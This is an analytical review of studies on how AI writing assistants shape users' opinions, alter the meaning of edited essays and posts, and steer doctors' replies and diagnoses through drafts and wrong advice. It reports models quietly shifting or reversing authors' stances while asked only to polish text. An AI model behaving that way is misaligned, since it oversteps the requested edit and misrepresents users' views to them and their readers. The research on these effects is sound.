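Bhat and colleagues compare this to agenda-setting, the influence of the news on which issues people consider important. They quote the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who wrote that the press may fail to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling people what to think about". The comparison is limited because a writer can raise any topic at any time. Unaided writers also choose only from the topics they happen to remember, which may depend on the morning's news. Some suggested topics are improvements.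 P16, for example, said that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind otherwise. Researchers worry more that many people may get the same selection of topics. In the 2023 sessions, posts written with either assistant covered a narrower range of topics than unaided posts.

Writers who disagree with a suggestion may still write about its topic instead of choosing their own. P5, who had a much more negative view of social media than the assistant, noticed early on that the suggestions were skewed. P5 said they were "making me want to argue against this" and wrote a reply to the points they raised. P12 also disagreed with a suggestion and wrote about the same subject from the opposite side. In a post of about five sentences, each sentence of rebuttal leaves less room for what the writer would have raised unprompted. A researcher who measured only stance would miss this effect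 and conclude that the AI had failed to influence these two writers, or had even pushed them away from its view.

P6, a trained writer, resisted differently, by typing too fast for suggestions to appear. P6 complained that the assistant suggested examples when the post still needed an overview. Typing that fast meant giving up the pauses P6 normally used to compose the next thought. Other skilled writers may manage better if they decide on their points beforehand. Hayes and Flower noticed that some people do all their planning before they start to write, while others plan as they write. Those who plan as they write should be more open to suggested topics, because they are still choosing topics when the first suggestion appears.

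### Why the writer's opinion might change as well

Reactive writing explains the content of the post, but a person can write a one-sided post without changing their opinion. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the 2026 experiments on attitudes, mentioned to PsyPost three of psychologists' explanations for why an attitude might change after writing: cognitive dissonance, self-perception and biased scanning. Default effects and anchoring are also possible explanations, though both explain the text better than the opinion.

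A default effect is the tendency to keep whatever option is already in place. The best-known source is Johnson and Goldstein's *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), which found that many more people count as organ donors in countries where they have to opt out than in countries where they have to sign up. P10 called the suggestions "more like a default". If a default effect is the main cause of their influence, that influence should depend on how easy the text is to accept, and people who accept nothing should be unaffected. The shift among people who used none of the suggested text counts against this explanation. So does the design of the tool, because a suggestion entered the text only if the writer pressed a key, which made rejection the default. A pre-filled label is a much better example of a default because it stays unless someone changes it.

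Anchoring, which Tversky and Kahneman described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), predicts that people adjust a suggestion too little and end up close to it. P7's deletion of "overall" fits this prediction well. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, most of the effect came from an analytical task in which people saw a complete answer, and a looser suggestion in a creative task had less influence. Anchoring would also predict this difference, although the two tasks differed in other ways. Anchoring explains P5 and P12 less well, because their disagreement took them further from the suggestion. The anchor in a later survey is also unclear, since the assistant never proposed an answer to the survey question.

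According to Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, as summarized in *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction*, people feel bad when they notice a conflict between related thoughts, such as "I oppose this" and "I have just argued for it", and this motivates them to remove the conflict. Since the text already exists, it may be easier for a writer to change their opinion. Later researchers added that the person must feel free to refuse, because someone who had no choice already has an excuse. On that version of the theory, a writer who feels in control should change their opinion more than one who feels pushed.

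In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested this without AI on 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. Two groups spent up to five minutes writing arguments for an unpopular university policy, usually higher tuition fees. The experimenters reminded one of these groups that taking part was voluntary and simply told the other to go ahead. A third group wrote about other policies. People who had argued for the unpopular policy became more favourable to it than the third group (d = 0.31, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.41). The reminder made practically no difference (d = 0.02).

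So a few minutes of writing can shift attitudes at least as much as the social media assistant did in 2023 (d of about 0.2). The AI may only need to change what people write, and the ordinary effects of writing could then change their attitudes. The result also casts doubt on the idea that feeling in control makes the shift larger, but it doesn't settle the question, because the group without the reminder didn't feel forced either. They rated their freedom to refuse at 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 9. Sleegers (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, discusses problems with this part of the design among the possible explanations. The experiment does suggest that a sense of freedom offers no protection, since the people who felt freer to refuse changed just as much.

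The evidence on discomfort is mixed. People who argued for the unpopular policy felt more conflicted than those who wrote about something else, as Festinger would expect. But within the group that got the reminder, those who felt worse ended up less favourable to the policy, even though discomfort should have pushed them toward it. Perhaps the people who hated the policy most felt worst and changed their views least. Dissonance is even harder to apply to AI suggestions. Most participants thought the suggestions were reasonable and denied any influence, so it isn't obvious what conflict they would have noticed. P2 did notice a conflict but didn't mind it.

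In the 1960s, Daryl Bem proposed self-perception theory, which explains attitude change without discomfort. It holds that people often work out their attitudes by looking at their own behaviour, much as an outsider would. For example, someone who has written three arguments for school tests might suppose that they are in favour of them. This should affect people most when they had no clear view beforehand. That would fit the apparently larger shift on standardized testing than on social media, if fewer people have a settled opinion about tests. The theory also fits writers who accept only suggestions they more or less agree with, because they have little conflict to resolve. Vaidis and colleagues doubt that it explains their own result, since their participants did report discomfort.

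In the 2026 experiment, warning people about the assistant's bias did not reduce the shift. This is another problem for self-perception theory, because someone who knows that a biased machine supplied an argument should treat it as poor evidence of their own opinion. It is also a problem for dissonance theory, because a warning gives writers an excuse for what is in the text. The result doesn't rule out either theory, since people may have forgotten the warning or believed they had allowed for it.

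Biased scanning avoids this difficulty. On this view, writing for one side makes people search their memory for reasons on that side, and those reasons come to mind first when someone asks for their opinion. The idea belongs to research on self-persuasion that goes back to Janis and King's 1954 experiments. The writer doesn't have to feel discomfort or accept any suggested text, only to think along the suggested lines. A warning wouldn't remove the reasons from memory. P1 described something very similar: "my thoughts went in that direction, and I started thinking less about the pros."

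A static list of the same arguments influenced people less than the autocomplete did. The published abstract, reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, concludes that greater accessibility of the biased information doesn't fully explain the influence. But accessibility may still matter when people develop the arguments themselves, which reading a list doesn't make them do. P7 accepted a general sentence and then supplied reasons for it from personal experience, and Bhat and colleagues suspect that this kind of elaboration is what persuades. Vaidis and colleagues add that self-persuasion works especially well when arguments come easily. An assistant that provides the first half of an argument presumably makes the second half easier.

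Biased scanning fits the existing results best, but no experiment has yet decided among the explanations, and more than one may be right. A useful test would ask some writers to rebut every suggestion they see. If they still moved toward the assistant's side, anchoring or simple exposure would be the likelier cause. If they moved away from it, the arguments they had written would matter more than the suggestions, as dissonance, self-perception and biased scanning all imply for different reasons. Telling half of those writers afterwards that the computer had chosen their side at random would then help isolate self-perception, because they could infer little about their own opinions from a text written to order but would remember its arguments just as easily.

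## Does ordinary AI editing change what an author means?

Most people who write with AI use assistants that nobody has deliberately slanted, and they ask for small edits, such as a clearer paragraph or correct grammar. If such an assistant changes the argument, the change comes from tendencies the model acquired in training. An author who asked only for better wording has little reason to check the argument again.

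*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) looked for such changes in two experiments. In one, people wrote an essay with or without a chatbot. In the other, AI models revised essays that students wrote before ChatGPT existed.

### Neutral essays on money and happiness

In the first experiment, researchers paid 100 native English speakers in the United States $8 each to write an essay answering the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 people to write alone and gave the other 55 a chat window running GPT-4o mini, which they could use as they liked. Before analysing the essays, the researchers divided these 55 by how much they had relied on the AI. They counted 28 as light users, because the AI had written less than 40% of their essays according to their own estimates and the chat logs, including 12 who had refused to let it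 write any of the essay. The other 27 were heavy users.

GPT-4o then sorted the essays by whether they argued yes, argued no or stayed neutral. Abdulhai and colleagues report that the proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative difference, not a rise of 69 percentage points. The 45 people who wrote alone outnumbered the 27 heavy users by 67%, so the two groups must have produced about the same number of neutral essays. The reported test result (t = 2.44) fits 19 or 20 in each group, which would be 42–44% of the people who wrote alone and 70–74% of the heavy users.

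These counts are a reconstruction, and the published figures are slightly inconsistent. The test implies 71 essays instead of 72, and the p-value is given as 0.017 in one place and below 0.036 in another. If the counts are roughly right, the result is fragile, because the difference would not have been statistically significant if GPT-4o had put two of the heavy users' neutral essays in another category.

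Selection is a bigger problem, because participants were randomly given access to the chatbot but chose how much to rely on it. People without a firm opinion about money and happiness may have been more likely to let the AI write their essay, and they might have written a neutral one anyway. Nobody can check this, because participants answered questions beforehand about AI and their writing habits but not about money. Comparing all 55 people who had the chatbot with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, since those groups were randomly assigned. If the light users were neutral about as often as the people who wrote alone, roughly 57% of the chatbot group and 43% of the other group would have written neutral essays, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance in groups of this size.

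The chatbot may still have made some essays more neutral. When one light user asked how money leads to happiness, it began its reply by calling the relationship "complex and multifaceted". That writer took arguments from the reply and wrote an essay in favour of money, but anyone who had pasted the reply in would have submitted a neutral essay. Heavy users rated their essays as much less in their own voice than people who wrote alone did, though the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays. But some people do think the answer depends on the circumstances, so a neutral essay doesn't necessarily distort its author's view.

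### Students' essays on self-driving cars

The second experiment avoids the selection problem because people and AI models revised the same drafts. In 2021, 86 university students wrote a newspaper opinion piece for or against self-driving cars. An expert commented on each draft, and the student revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and tried five instructions, ranging from correcting the grammar to expanding the essay.

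The researchers measured how far each revision moved from its draft using an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar lists, so each essay can be treated as a point, and the distance between two points indicates how much the essays differ. The researchers then plotted the essays along the two directions in which the points varied most and drew an arrow from each draft to its revision. The arrows for the students' own revisions were short and pointed in many directions, while most of the arrows for the AI revisions were long, pointed the same way, and ended in an area with no student essays.

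Long arrows don't prove that the arguments changed, because embeddings also reflect style, which changed a great deal. When asked to improve the essay generally, the models cut pronouns by 40–60% and used 57–90% more adjectives. The loss of pronouns may also affect the argument if "I" and "we" disappear because the model has removed the author's own experience.

The names of the instructions can also mislead. The "minimal" edit was a request to "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which calls for much more than minimal changes. The grammar instruction was narrow, but in the main analysis the models also received the expert's comments, many of which concerned claims and evidence. On one embedding model, the average shift after a grammar request was 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini with those comments, compared with 0.012 and 0.013 without them. Someone who asks for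 grammar corrections without supplying comments can therefore expect much smaller changes than the main result suggests.

Even a revision for grammar can change an author's meaning. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, revising for grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. Haiku dropped "perhaps" and reversed the student's reason, so the new sentence contradicts itself by presenting an argument for the cars as the reason to wait. The model may have swapped the two sides by accident while replacing "perks" and "cons" with more formal words.

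One student's draft listed four objections to self-driving cars before supporting them. GPT-5 mini's general revision kept that conclusion but reduced the objections to an admission that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation. Abdulhai and colleagues say that the models frequently changed students' conclusions, but they give examples like this one and don't count how often it happened.

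### What readers conclude about the author

An author's meaning also depends on what readers take from the text. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, 1,501 UK adults each responded to three political proposals. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the list or the original paragraph, and the participant edited it until it reflected their opinion. Another 10,017 people, who didn't know AI was involved, read the paragraphs and answered 29 questions about the texts and their authors, giving 2.9 million ratings across 10,008 paragraphs.

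When writers had used AI, readers thought their political opinions were more extreme, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale. The writers also seemed more confident (7.8 points) and slightly less open to changing their minds (0.8), and their paragraphs seemed clearer (9.5) and far more informative (23.4). They came across as more optimistic and less angry, and readers were more likely to think they were well educated, had a high income and spoke English as their first language.

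Most of the writers approved of the text that gave these impressions. They edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, usually very lightly, and preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases. The main analysis left out the cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, so its figures describe text that people might really have used. But when asked how acceptable various changes would be, writers gave seeming clearer an average of 81 out of 100 and seeming more politically extreme only 35.

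AI changed readers' impressions less when it started from the writer's full paragraph. Across the 20 questions with a 100-point scale, the average change was 10.5 points when the AI received only the rating and 10.2 when it received the list of reasons. The change was 6.0 points when the AI was asked to "improve" the full paragraph and 4.8 when it was asked to "rewrite" it. AI editing therefore had about half the effect of AI drafting, but it still changed readers' impressions even when the author had already written out the whole argument.

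These results seem to conflict with those from the essays on money, where heavy AI use was associated with neutrality. The difference may be because the British writers had always told the model their position, even if only as a number, so it had a side to argue. Someone who gives a chatbot only the question may get its usual balanced answer. If so, an assistant could make undecided people sound more neutral and people with an opinion sound more extreme.

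The ratings measure change from each writer's own paragraph, which may have stated the writer's opinion poorly. In about half of the cases where writers preferred the AI's version, they said it reflected their opinion better, and some of them may have been right. If someone strongly supports a proposal but writes a hesitant paragraph about it, an AI edit will make them seem more extreme and also give readers a more accurate idea of their view. The ratings show that impressions changed, but not how often they became less accurate.

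The change in impressions affected readers' opinions. In a further experiment with 7,996 people, AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the same writers' own paragraphs. The difference was 2.9 points where AI had changed readers' impressions a lot and almost zero where it had changed them little.

### Polished posts that change sides

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) presents research from Oxford and Potsdam into AI tools that polish social media posts. Mehrotra's *AI tools can quietly shift your opinions* (2026) and TechNews' *AI 幫潤飾貼文也悄悄改變立場？* (2026) reported on the research in July 2026. The experiment had no human participants, so it measured the stance of the posts, not their authors' attitudes.

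Tsirtsis and colleagues gave nine models human-written texts on 13 contested topics. The models had to turn an argument into a post or improve an existing post, as a tool on LinkedIn did until the company withdrew it this year. They had a standing instruction to make posts clear and concise while "keeping the user's voice and meaning". The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing its embedding with the average embeddings of texts that people had labelled for or against. This method identified the correct side for 87% of the human-written posts.

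All the models pushed posts in a consistent direction on most topics. The table gives the percentage of posts that changed sides, according to this scoring, when a model improved them. Gemma 3 12B is a small open model from Google, and GPT-5.6 Luna was the only proprietary model in the experiment.

| Topic | Gemma: for → against | Gemma: against → for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → for |
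|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Abortion | 1.7% | 16.6% | 0.9% | 5.6% |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

Nearly all the posts about feminism and climate change that changed sides moved in one direction. Random errors alone would have moved posts about equally often in both directions, as happened with posts about Trump. GPT-5.6 Luna changed far fewer posts than Gemma, but mostly in the same direction.

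Some of these reversals are obvious. A post that mocked alarm about melting ice ended with the hashtag "#climatechangehoax". One model's improved version took the alarm seriously and ended with "#ClimateAction". Another model turned a post with the hashtag "#AbortionIsMurder" into one with "#ProChoice". Most authors would notice such changes before posting, so Tsirtsis and colleagues left reversals out of their main analysis. They looked for smaller shifts in posts that stayed on the same side, and found them. For example, a sarcastic post by a feminist scored 0.70, and a model's cheerful, proud version of it scored 0.97.

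The scoring method may exaggerate both kinds of change. Polishing makes a post more polite and positive. If supporters of feminism also tend to write more positively than its opponents, a polite objection could be scored as support. Feminism had the most reversals for both models and the least accurate scoring, at 82%. As a check, the researchers gave Gemma instructions with various political viewpoints, and the scores moved as expected. This shows that the scores respond to opinion, but not that they ignore tone. Human readers would have been useful, and the researchers suggest involving them in future work.

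The paper's claim about collective opinion comes from a mathematical model of a social network. Each person i starts with an opinion xᵢ(0) and repeatedly averages it with the opinions in other people's posts:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ · xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · f(xⱼ(t))

Here λᵢ is how stubborn the person is, Wᵢⱼ is how much person j influences them, and f is the AI edit, which turns the opinion j holds into the one j's post expresses. Suppose each edit moves an opinion a fraction 1 − m of the way toward a point set by the AI. If everyone is equally stubborn and equally influential overall, the average opinion eventually shifts by (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) times the effect of a single round of editing. With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.8, this factor is 0.7 / 0.44, or about 1.6.

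When 60% of users posted AI-edited text in simulations on a real Twitter network, the shift was up to 8.9 times the effect of one round. The model assumes that these users publish every edit and that readers take each post at face value. It explains how a small slant could grow, but there is no evidence yet that public opinion has shifted this way.

### How can the meaning change if the content stays the same?

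More reassuringly, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) reports that AI rewriting keeps the core of what people wrote, though it makes their styles more alike. In one experiment, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polished 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all written before ChatGPT. The complexity of the writing usually varied less afterwards. When Llama 3 rephrased the stories, for example, the variance fell by half.

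The researchers compared the content of each text and its rewritten version by calculating the cosine similarity of their embeddings. This measures how closely the embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 meaning identical directions. Across their collections of texts, 87% of the scores were above 0.95.

An edit could reverse an author's conclusion and still leave a similarity score of 0.95, because the conclusion may be only a small part of what an embedding records. Suppose, to simplify greatly, that an embedding consisted of 40 numbers, each either 1 or −1, with 39 recording an essay's subject, vocabulary and structure and the last one its conclusion. If an edit reversed only the conclusion, the similarity would be (39 − 1) / 40 = 0.95. Real embeddings don't have a separate number for the conclusion, but two essays about self-driving cars that differ only in their conclusions still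 have a great deal in common.

Similarity scores also don't measure the direction of a change. If an AI makes a thousand posts slightly more favourable to gun control, each may still be very similar to its original. The scores would look the same if half of the posts had become slightly more favourable and half slightly less. Tsirtsis and colleagues could find a consistent slant because they measured where each post stood between for and against.

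Abdulhai and colleagues also used embeddings, so their disagreement with Sourati and colleagues comes partly from what they compared. Because all 86 students wrote about self-driving cars, their essays lie close together, and a shift that would be tiny next to the distance between a Reddit story and a research abstract can look large. Abdulhai and colleagues could also compare AI edits with the students' revisions, whereas the similarity scores compare each rewritten text only with its original. An edit could score above 0.95 and so count as close to the original, yet still move an essay further than its author would have.

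The kinds of text also differ. A story or an abstract rarely takes a side in a public controversy, so an edit usually has no stance to change. Sourati and colleagues also studied texts by authors whose political party was known. After AI rewriting, a classifier (a program that guessed the author's party from the text) more often labelled Republicans as Democrats, and the effect was large (d = 1.35). The classifier may have been responding to style, since a more formal text could resemble Democrats' writing without expressing their views. Even so, a reader who relies on the same cues could misjudge the author's politics.

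The findings are consistent with each other if ordinary AI editing usually preserves a text's subject and most of its points, but sometimes changes the strength of the author's view and occasionally the view itself. Even a change in strength can matter in a grading criterion. If an AI edit turns "must tell the patient to call an ambulance" into "should encourage the patient to consider calling an ambulance", an embedding model would probably rate the two versions as very similar, but the second is easier to meet.

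## Do experts keep their own judgement when they start from an AI draft?

Unlike an AI edit, which starts from the author's argument, an AI draft supplies the argument itself. The hopeful view is that experts will correct whatever they think is wrong in the draft. For example, a cardiologist would change a sentence saying that chest pain can wait until next week. The draft would then save typing and perhaps improve the tone, but the medical content would still be the cardiologist's own. If this is right, an edited draft should say roughly what the same expert would have said unaided, and experts who disagree with each other should still disagree after editing the same draft.

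### Six oncologists

Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) reported an early test from a Boston hospital in *The effect of using a large language model*. GPT-4 generated 100 fictional cancer patients, each with a question about a symptom, and an oncologist edited the cases to make them realistic. GPT-4 also drafted a reply to each patient. Six fully qualified radiation oncologists then answered 26 messages each, first writing their own replies and later editing GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send.

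The doctors' replies averaged 34 words when they wrote their own, but 160 words when they edited AI drafts, which averaged 169 words before editing.

Two other doctors sorted the content of each reply into ten categories. Compared with the oncologists' own replies, the drafts less often told patients to come in, urgently or otherwise, and less often said what the doctor would do next. They more often explained the condition, suggested things patients could do for themselves, and gave a plan in case the symptom got worse. The mix of content in the edited replies differed significantly from that in the doctors' own replies (p < 0.0001) but not from that in the drafts (p = 0.81).

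The doctors also agreed with each other more. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa for clinical content averaged 0.10 when two oncologists answered the same patient unaided, and rose to 0.52 when they edited the same AI draft. Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors were adopting the model's assessment of the patient, not just its wording.

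That suspicion is reasonable, but the numbers don't prove it. A p-value of 0.81 means the test found no difference, which is weaker than showing there was none. To show that two sets of replies are practically the same, researchers must decide in advance how large a difference they would still consider negligible, then rule out anything larger. The test also compared overall totals. If one doctor added "come in today" to a reply and another deleted it from a different one, the totals would stay the same even though both had used their own judgement.

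The instructions may also explain some of the similarity. A doctor who has to make a draft acceptable looks for things that are wrong with it, and can leave in a lot that is merely fine. P7 applied the same low standard to the suggestions about social media. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where the researchers worked, 58% of the drafts were acceptable without editing. If two doctors each leave an acceptable draft mostly unchanged, their final versions will be very similar, whatever they would have written themselves.

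Length is another complication. A 34-word reply has room for one or two points, so a doctor who leaves out advice on self-care may not have had time for it. The doctors may have been glad to send much of what the drafts added. But length doesn't explain the missing instructions to come in, because the edited replies were nearly five times as long. If those replies left out the instructions as often as the drafts did, as the overall comparison suggests, the draft probably changed what some patients would have been told to do.

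All the doctors wrote their own replies first, and this order may have affected the results. By the second stage they might have been tired of the cases and more willing to accept a draft uncritically, which would exaggerate the draft's influence. But they had also already worked out an answer to each message, which should have made it easier to notice when a draft said something else and so would reduce its influence. The patients were also imaginary, so a careless reply could not hurt anyone.

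The doctors did notice dangerous drafts. In 11 of 156 ratings, they judged that a draft could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and in one that it could cause death. Usually GPT-4 had misjudged how urgent the problem was or had failed to convey it. It therefore remains plausible that doctors keep their own judgement when a draft contains a blatant error, but this looks doubtful when an acceptable draft leaves out something they would have said.

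### Drafts in real hospital inboxes

Doctors with real patients can ignore the AI draft, and usually do. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, list live systems in which clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. In the system with 17.5% use, the figure later rose to 35.8%, after nurses joined the trial, but clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, review 35 studies of AI drafts and also report low adoption and almost universal editing.

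These rates don't show exactly how often experts rejected the drafts. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used drafts 19.4% of the time. But the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so many drafts may have gone unused because no reply was needed, not because they were wrong. The physicians favoured shorter drafts, which is unsurprising if their own replies would have been 34 words long.

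Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital for 16 weeks as they sent 919 messages. For each one, the clinician saw the patient's message and an AI draft, then chose to start from the draft or from a blank reply. They started from the draft in 58% of cases (529 messages). By the study's main measure, the final message matched more than a tenth of the draft in only 227 of these, or about a quarter of all 919 messages.

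In the 227 messages where clinicians kept the draft, a median of 86% of the words matched it. The other 302 are harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that some clinicians clicked on the draft by mistake and then deleted it, but on a second measure of overlap, a median of 58% of the words in these messages matched the draft, compared with 16% for replies started from blank. If most of these clinicians had deleted the draft and started again, the median should have been close to 16%. The cutoff of a tenth probably makes clinicians look more independent than they were.

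In one of the published examples, a doctor changed the advice in the AI draft and added new content. A patient had recently had norovirus and was due to send in a stool sample. The draft said that the virus can remain in the stool for up to three weeks and recommended waiting that long. The doctor recommended four weeks, named the test, explained what would happen if the result was high, and wished the patient well.

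Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, give similar examples from San Diego. In one, the draft told a patient with elbow pain that an x-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The doctor kept only the opening sentence, which was about the patient's knee, and wrote that an x-ray was unlikely to show much unless there had been a fall or a blow, and that the patient should come in for an examination first. In another, the draft offered to prescribe the dose the pharmacy had in stock. The doctor worried that this dose was rather high and asked what the patient thought, but kept the draft's pleasantries and covered its topics in the same order.

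These examples show that a text can keep a lot of the AI's wording after an expert has changed the part that matters. Researchers chose them, so the examples don't show how often doctors make such changes.

The oncologists in Chen and colleagues' study seem to have followed the AI much more closely than these doctors did, perhaps because they had to use every draft. In a live system, doctors mostly keep the drafts they already agree with and write their own replies to the rest. The drafts may also have been a poor match for many of these doctors. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes research on 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors, reports that AI replies often differ from what clinicians would say. The related paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), concludes that models need to adapt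 to individual clinicians' preferences. This makes sense if doctors writing without AI agree with each other as little as the oncologists did, because no single draft could then suit them all.

Low adoption still doesn't prove independent judgement. The Dutch clinicians had the draft in front of them before they chose to start from a blank reply, and in earlier experiments, people who accepted none of the autocomplete suggestions still shifted toward the position those suggestions favoured. The 16% overlap between replies written from scratch and the unused drafts may just reflect common words. To find out, the researchers would have needed to compare them with replies from clinicians who had never seen a draft.

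A San Diego hospital randomly assigned 52 volunteers to get AI drafts of replies immediately or three weeks later, and also tracked 70 doctors who got none. Drafts made replies 17.9% longer on average (95% confidence interval 10.1% to 26.2%), including replies for which the doctor ignored the draft. Reading time rose by 21.8%, and writing time didn't change significantly. The researchers compared the length of the replies but not their clinical content, so the extra text could be medical advice or just a friendlier greeting.

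### Doctors given wrong advice

On the hopeful view, experts will also catch an AI's mistakes. Several trials have tested this by giving doctors incorrect advice. Most of them used a recommended diagnosis instead of a draft to edit, so they are indirect evidence about writing, but the doctors' conclusions can be checked against a correct answer.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors in the trial had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's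 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, as marked by graders who didn't know which doctors had seen the errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if scores on the other three were unaffected, the errors would have lowered scores on the flawed cases by about 28 points.

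The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of this large difference was harm from the wrong advice. The doctors with flawed advice saw three wrong answers and also missed the benefit of three correct ones. Other research suggests that wrong advice is harmful in itself. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, cites a simulated task in which wrong AI recommendations lowered the accuracy of 223 health professionals below their baseline. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations also made clinicians less accurate. Showing them visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not solve the problem.

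Counting how often experts agree with an AI's wrong answers can overstate its influence, because the experts may have been wrong without it too. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists read lung tissue samples with and without AI. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's diagnosis matched its wrong answer in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist's diagnosis without AI had also been wrong. In the other 12, the diagnosis had changed from right to wrong.

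Twelve in more than 5,000 is reassuring for patients, and the AI also helped to correct 477 diagnoses. It is less reassuring about the pathologists' independence, since harm was rare mainly because the model was seldom wrong. Apart from the 93 matches, the model was wrong in 27 readings, so at most 39 of the pathologists' readings (12 plus 27) could have started out right when the model was wrong. The 12 that changed to the model's answer were therefore at least 31% of the readings that started out right in those cases.

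Dermatologists abandoned correct answers at a similar rate when the AI was wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered multiple-choice dermatology questions, then saw the answer and sources given by an AI system called CORA and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the changes corrected 110 wrong answers and made 23 right answers wrong. In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the doctor switched in 17 of them (35%).

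Doctors gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one of CORA's sources supported its wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when they thought none did. The researchers didn't vary the citations at random, so doctors who already found the answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Either way, these doctors were looking at evidence and judging it, so an expert who checks a draft's references might still accept its mistake.

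Some results are more favourable to experts. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that general cardiologists found clinically significant inventions in 6.5% of an AI system's responses, that cardiologists usually caught such errors, and that cardiologists with the AI made fewer errors overall. (The 6.5% can't include any inventions that the cardiologists themselves missed.)

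Experts can also fail to follow an AI when it is right. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of the 50 doctors in their trial access to a chatbot alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that these doctors had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without the chatbot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had the chatbot were not copying its answers. However, they had to decide what to ask it, so the result may not apply to experts who start from a complete AI draft.

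### Does more expertise give more protection?

Comparing people with different amounts of experience is a more direct test of whether knowledge helps. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

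Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. Experience clearly helped, since the three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right. But when the suggestions were wrong, even the very experienced made mistakes on more than half the images, which they would presumably have rated much better alone. Radiologists might lose trust in a real product that was wrong this often, though those in the study also had only ten correct answers in a row in which to develop that trust.

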